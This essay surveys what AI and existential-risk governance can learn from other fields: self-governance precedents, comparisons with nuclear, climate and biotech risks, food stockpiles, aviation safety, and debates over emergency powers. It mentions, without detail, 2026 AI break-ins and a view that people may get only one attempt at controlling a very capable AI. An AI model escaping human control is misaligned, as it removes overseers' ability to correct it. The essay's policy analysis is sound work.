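AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be so common in other fields that people working on AI will get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception. The AI break-ins of 2026 support the first possibility because developers learned from them, but they learned only about failures small enough to survive.

The survey was quick and its ratings were uncertain. On the most generous estimates, more than half the cases might have scored higher than Szilard. A high score also doesn't mean the action was wise. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famines that never came, scored higher than Asilomar. The survey is therefore better evidence that foresight without feedback is rare than of how to achieve it.

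Restraint by the people who develop a technology also seems to be rare. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for private groups that had coordinated with little government involvement. Six cases somewhat resembled AI development, and the two most successful were Asilomar and a 1939 effort by Szilard and other physicists to keep nuclear fission research secret.

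The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 study lists factors that seem to make self-governance more likely. It helps if the risk is salient, the field is small, and the government looks likely to step in otherwise. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helps. Six cases are too few to show which of these factors matter. Several also apply less to AI than they did to physics. A company can release a model without a journal's approval, and many of its rivals are in other countries.

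Szilard's push for secrecy only partly succeeded. French physicists refused to wait and published their results in April 1939, and secrecy did not take hold among physicists in Britain and the United States until the following year. The training and professional norms that Sundaram favours may be enough for routine safety, but the 1939 case shows how easily one group can defeat a voluntary secrecy agreement.

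### What other risks suggest about AI

*Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarises a 2022 chapter by Seth Baum and three colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They compared AI with four better-studied risks, each resembling it in a different way. Biotechnology is dangerous but has many benefits. Nuclear weapons matter to the strategy of major powers. Global warming comes partly from powerful companies seeking profit. Asteroids could do the most severe kind of damage, and governments learned to take them seriously even though people used to laugh at the idea.

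The four comparisons led to these lessons:

- Extreme severity may not be enough to make anyone act.
- People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual outlook affect how they see a risk, perhaps most when its size is uncertain.
- Success often depends on support from people who stand to lose.
- Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

The lesson about people who stand to lose is the most useful, because governments can use it to identify whom to win over. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. An AI company might similarly accept a limit that also held back its rivals. The lesson about wider conditions applies to nearly every policy, and officials can do little with it.

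Even a more detailed comparison would be limited, because each of the four risks shares one trait with AI but none combines commercial profit, military value, wide benefits and extreme stakes. A method that worked against one of these obstacles might fail against all of them together. For example, governments could keep weapons-grade uranium out of private hands because hardly any business needed it.

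Bommasani and colleagues included failures among their cases, which makes their comparisons more informative than a list of successes. They focused on moments when regulation could plausibly have changed the outcome, and used documents from the time as well as later scholarship. Besides tobacco, they examined the early internet, the energy industry and, more briefly, pesticides, building codes and seat belts.

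The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers had warned about weak security by the 1970s, but little had changed by 1988, when a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial, which illustrates the later stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology's problems are clear but hard to fix. Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments should build in safety early.

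Bommasani and colleagues' energy case is closer to existential risk, because the evidence came from models before most of the harm occurred. The American oil industry's trade association commissioned a 1968 report that warned carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later made projections that proved 63–83% accurate, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment of what companies knew would have helped governments act sooner.

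Independent assessment of the fossil fuel industry's climate research probably would have helped climate policy, but perhaps less than its proponents suggest. They note that academic scientists were independently making similar projections, so governments already had much of the information. Free riding and the cost of replacing fossil fuels would still have been obstacles to cutting emissions. The case for independent assessment is stronger for AI, because outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's tests.

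Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons have limits. AI and pathogens cross borders, whereas a state can enforce a building code within its own. A driver can reduce the risk of dying in a crash by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Policymakers may also have less time to settle arguments about AI than they had with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, yet 65% of Americans in a 1984 poll still opposed laws that would make people wear them.

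### A transfer that holds: food stocks

Finland stores enough grain to feed its people for at least six months. The reserve is meant for war, a failed harvest or a break in trade, but it would also help if a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war reduced sunlight. The comparison does well on all four criteria.

A government that stores food pays for it and feeds its own citizens, so it has no reason to wait for other countries. Stored food is useful whatever caused the harvest to fail. There are many past famines to learn from, including some that stocks alone would not have prevented. The economist Amartya Sen argued that many people starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 more because they could no longer afford food than because there was too little of it. A stockpile therefore needs a rationing plan, and officials can weigh the grain and rehearse the plan before a catastrophe.

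The eruption of Tambora in 1815 gives some idea of the scale. The following year became known as the year without a summer, and crops failed in much of Europe and the north-eastern United States. If a country that normally grows what it eats loses 30% of its harvest two years running, it is short of 60% of a year's food. A six-month stock covers 50%, and eating 5% less in each year covers the rest.

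Food stocks would not be enough in every disaster. If food production stopped for four years, as one model of a large nuclear war suggests, the same grain would cover only an eighth of what people needed. Governments would then need other foods that can grow with little sunlight, and they have far less experience with those than with storing grain.

### A transfer that fails: learning from crashes

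Some people want AI or biotechnology to have a safety system like aviation's, in which experts investigate every accident and regulators apply the findings everywhere. The model is tempting because flying has become so safe. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

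Much of aviation's safety came from investigating crashes. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of commercial jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the metal cracked. Manufacturers then designed stronger cabins. This method requires an accident that leaves wreckage, investigators and similar aircraft to repair, so it can't work for a catastrophe that leaves no one to investigate.

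Aviation meets three of the four criteria. Commercial pressure gives companies an incentive to cut corners, there have been a huge number of flights, and failures are unusually well documented. But it fails the fourth because its excellent safety record is partly a product of trial and error, which existential risk rules out. Building codes have the same problem, since Bommasani and colleagues credit the codes' success to "significant trial and error".

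A record without disasters is much stronger evidence of safety in aviation than in nuclear policy, because there are far more flights to count than years. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. The world's airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so one year without a fatal crash would suggest a risk below 1 in 10 million per flight. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, which only suggests that the risk is below 3.7% a year. At 3.7% a year, the chance of a war within a century would be about 98%.

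Aircraft makers test extensively before anyone flies, but regulators still rely on experience to catch what the tests miss, which may make this approach harder to copy than it seems. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash followed, but people were still able to correct this terrible mistake.

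Confidential reporting of near misses, a smaller part of the aviation safety system, does carry over. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost hit the same mountain for the same reason, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system that gives pilots partial protection from punishment if they admit mistakes. AI developers and laboratories also have near misses, and could share them in the same way. The new AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents to officials. A similar rule could have prevented the 1974 crash only if officials had passed the warning on to other airlines.

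### Critics who find existential risk too isolated

Some researchers think the field has borrowed too little from other fields. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, apply a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard harm people, such as badly built houses, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. In January 2010, an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people. The next month, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 500 people, largely because Chile had enforced much stricter building standards.

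Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk concentrates on spectacular hazards and neglects slower, duller routes to existential catastrophe, which they call "boring apocalypses". Their examples of vulnerability include centralised electricity grids, dependence on a few staple crops, and nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning that might be false. They also worry that politicians could use a simple technical fix, such as better vaccine production, as an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

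Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that leading texts on existential risk equate risk with hazard, while climate science and disaster research also study vulnerability, exposure and the dangers created by the response. They think it is naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, and would instead ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, including by making other disasters worse.

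This criticism is convincing about the early literature but fits less well now. The defence-in-depth scheme that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published in 2020 gives resilience the same standing as prevention. Disaster experts and existential-risk researchers are also evidently talking to each other. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of ways to list possible crises, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster agency that combined hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures and examined which could escalate to an existential catastrophe.

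However, the wider approach makes it harder for governments to choose what to fund. Almost anything that weakens a society could add to the risk of extinction, and estimating how much each factor adds is even harder than estimating the chance of a single hazard. Studying vulnerability is therefore most useful to officials when it identifies a specific repair that would help in many disasters, such as protecting a power grid.

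Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of the solar system uninhabitable, would be so extreme that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter. No building code would help, so governments' only option would be to prevent the hazard itself.

### Critics who find the comparisons misleading

Other researchers have the opposite worry, that every comparison with another field is misleading because an existential catastrophe is final. Bostrom's argument about trial and error lends support to this worry, and AI Impacts cites Eliezer Yudkowsky for the view that people may get only one attempt at controlling a very capable AI. If so, engineers could learn the wrong habits from recoverable failures, however many they study.

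The historical record is also limited because researchers can study only disasters that somebody survived. They would find no past crisis that ended humanity whether the chance each time had been one in a million or one in ten. Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines arguments from humanity's long survival, but it is a good reason not to treat surviving the Cold War as proof that deterrence is safe.

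These arguments are strongest for the last step of a catastrophe. The earlier steps of an engineered pandemic have well-documented precedents. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, outbreaks have crossed borders, and governments have seen which measures slowed them. These precedents can help estimate how likely an accident is and how likely the resulting outbreak is to spread worldwide, but they provide little evidence about whether the last survivors would recover.

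Some risks don't have such separate steps. A mirror bacterium that could live in the wild might be beyond control by the time anyone noticed it. A 10 km asteroid would affect the whole world at once, though astronomers can practise finding and deflecting smaller ones. The finality of extinction matters less when people can observe or rehearse more of the steps leading to it.

### Does an exceptional danger justify exceptional powers?

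The claim that existential risk is unlike anything else can also be used to excuse governments from ordinary limits. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine a proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears to treat humanity's survival as a security issue. In security politics, a threat to something vital justifies measures that would normally be unacceptable. Hobson and Corry point out that a threat is usually direct and looming, whereas a risk can be uncertain and distant. Emergency measures justified by a danger that may be centuries away may stay in place indefinitely.

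They also ask who would decide what protecting humanity requires. Powerful states might present their own interests as humanity's, and a small security elite might end up making the decisions. Their article is conceptual and gives no cases of this happening in the name of existential risk, but the concern is plausible because governments have often made similar claims about national security.

The most discussed example is the surveillance that Bostrom suggests might be needed to survive a civilisation-destroying technology. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would help monitor the recordings, and officials could send drones or police to stop a suspect. Bostrom presents it as a response to a hypothetical technology, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications,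 and promoted it to a wide audience.

Surveillance on this scale could itself lead to a permanent worldwide tyranny, which could count as an existential catastrophe under most definitions. If the system halved a 2% risk of extinction but created a more than 1% chance of permanent tyranny, it would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Nobody can measure either probability, and the people who would run the system have an interest in believing that the risk of tyranny is small.

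We can learn a lot about emergency powers from history, because the temptation to abuse them doesn't depend on the hazard. Cremer and Kemp call the urge to reassert authority in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and its provisions helped support a surveillance network that lasted for years. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president sole power to order a launch.

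Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters finding that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as a government may use more emergency powers because its response is already going badly. There are counterexamples too, since most democracies lifted their Covid-19 lockdowns once the danger had fallen.

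*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that attempts to solve existential risk once and for all by getting rid of political disagreement follow the same logic as genocide. This is a serious objection to a plan for total control, but it has little bearing on a telescope survey or a grain store, which, like most existential-risk policy, needs only ordinary laws and budgets.

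Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or delay dangerous technologies than monitor everyone who might use them. They cite the 1976 convention against military use of weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam, and say it seems to have curtailed further research. By the criteria above, this precedent is limited because weather modification had given armies little advantage, so they lost little by giving it up. Countries would also lose little by banning mirror bacteria, but they would lose much more by banning advanced AI.

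They also want citizens' assemblies and ordinary voters to approve policies on existential risk. Their evidence includes assemblies on climate change that recommended far-reaching measures after members studied the subject. Public approval seems a sensible condition for any policy that restricts freedom, but it may not lead to enough preparation, since voters tend to reward disaster relief more than prevention.
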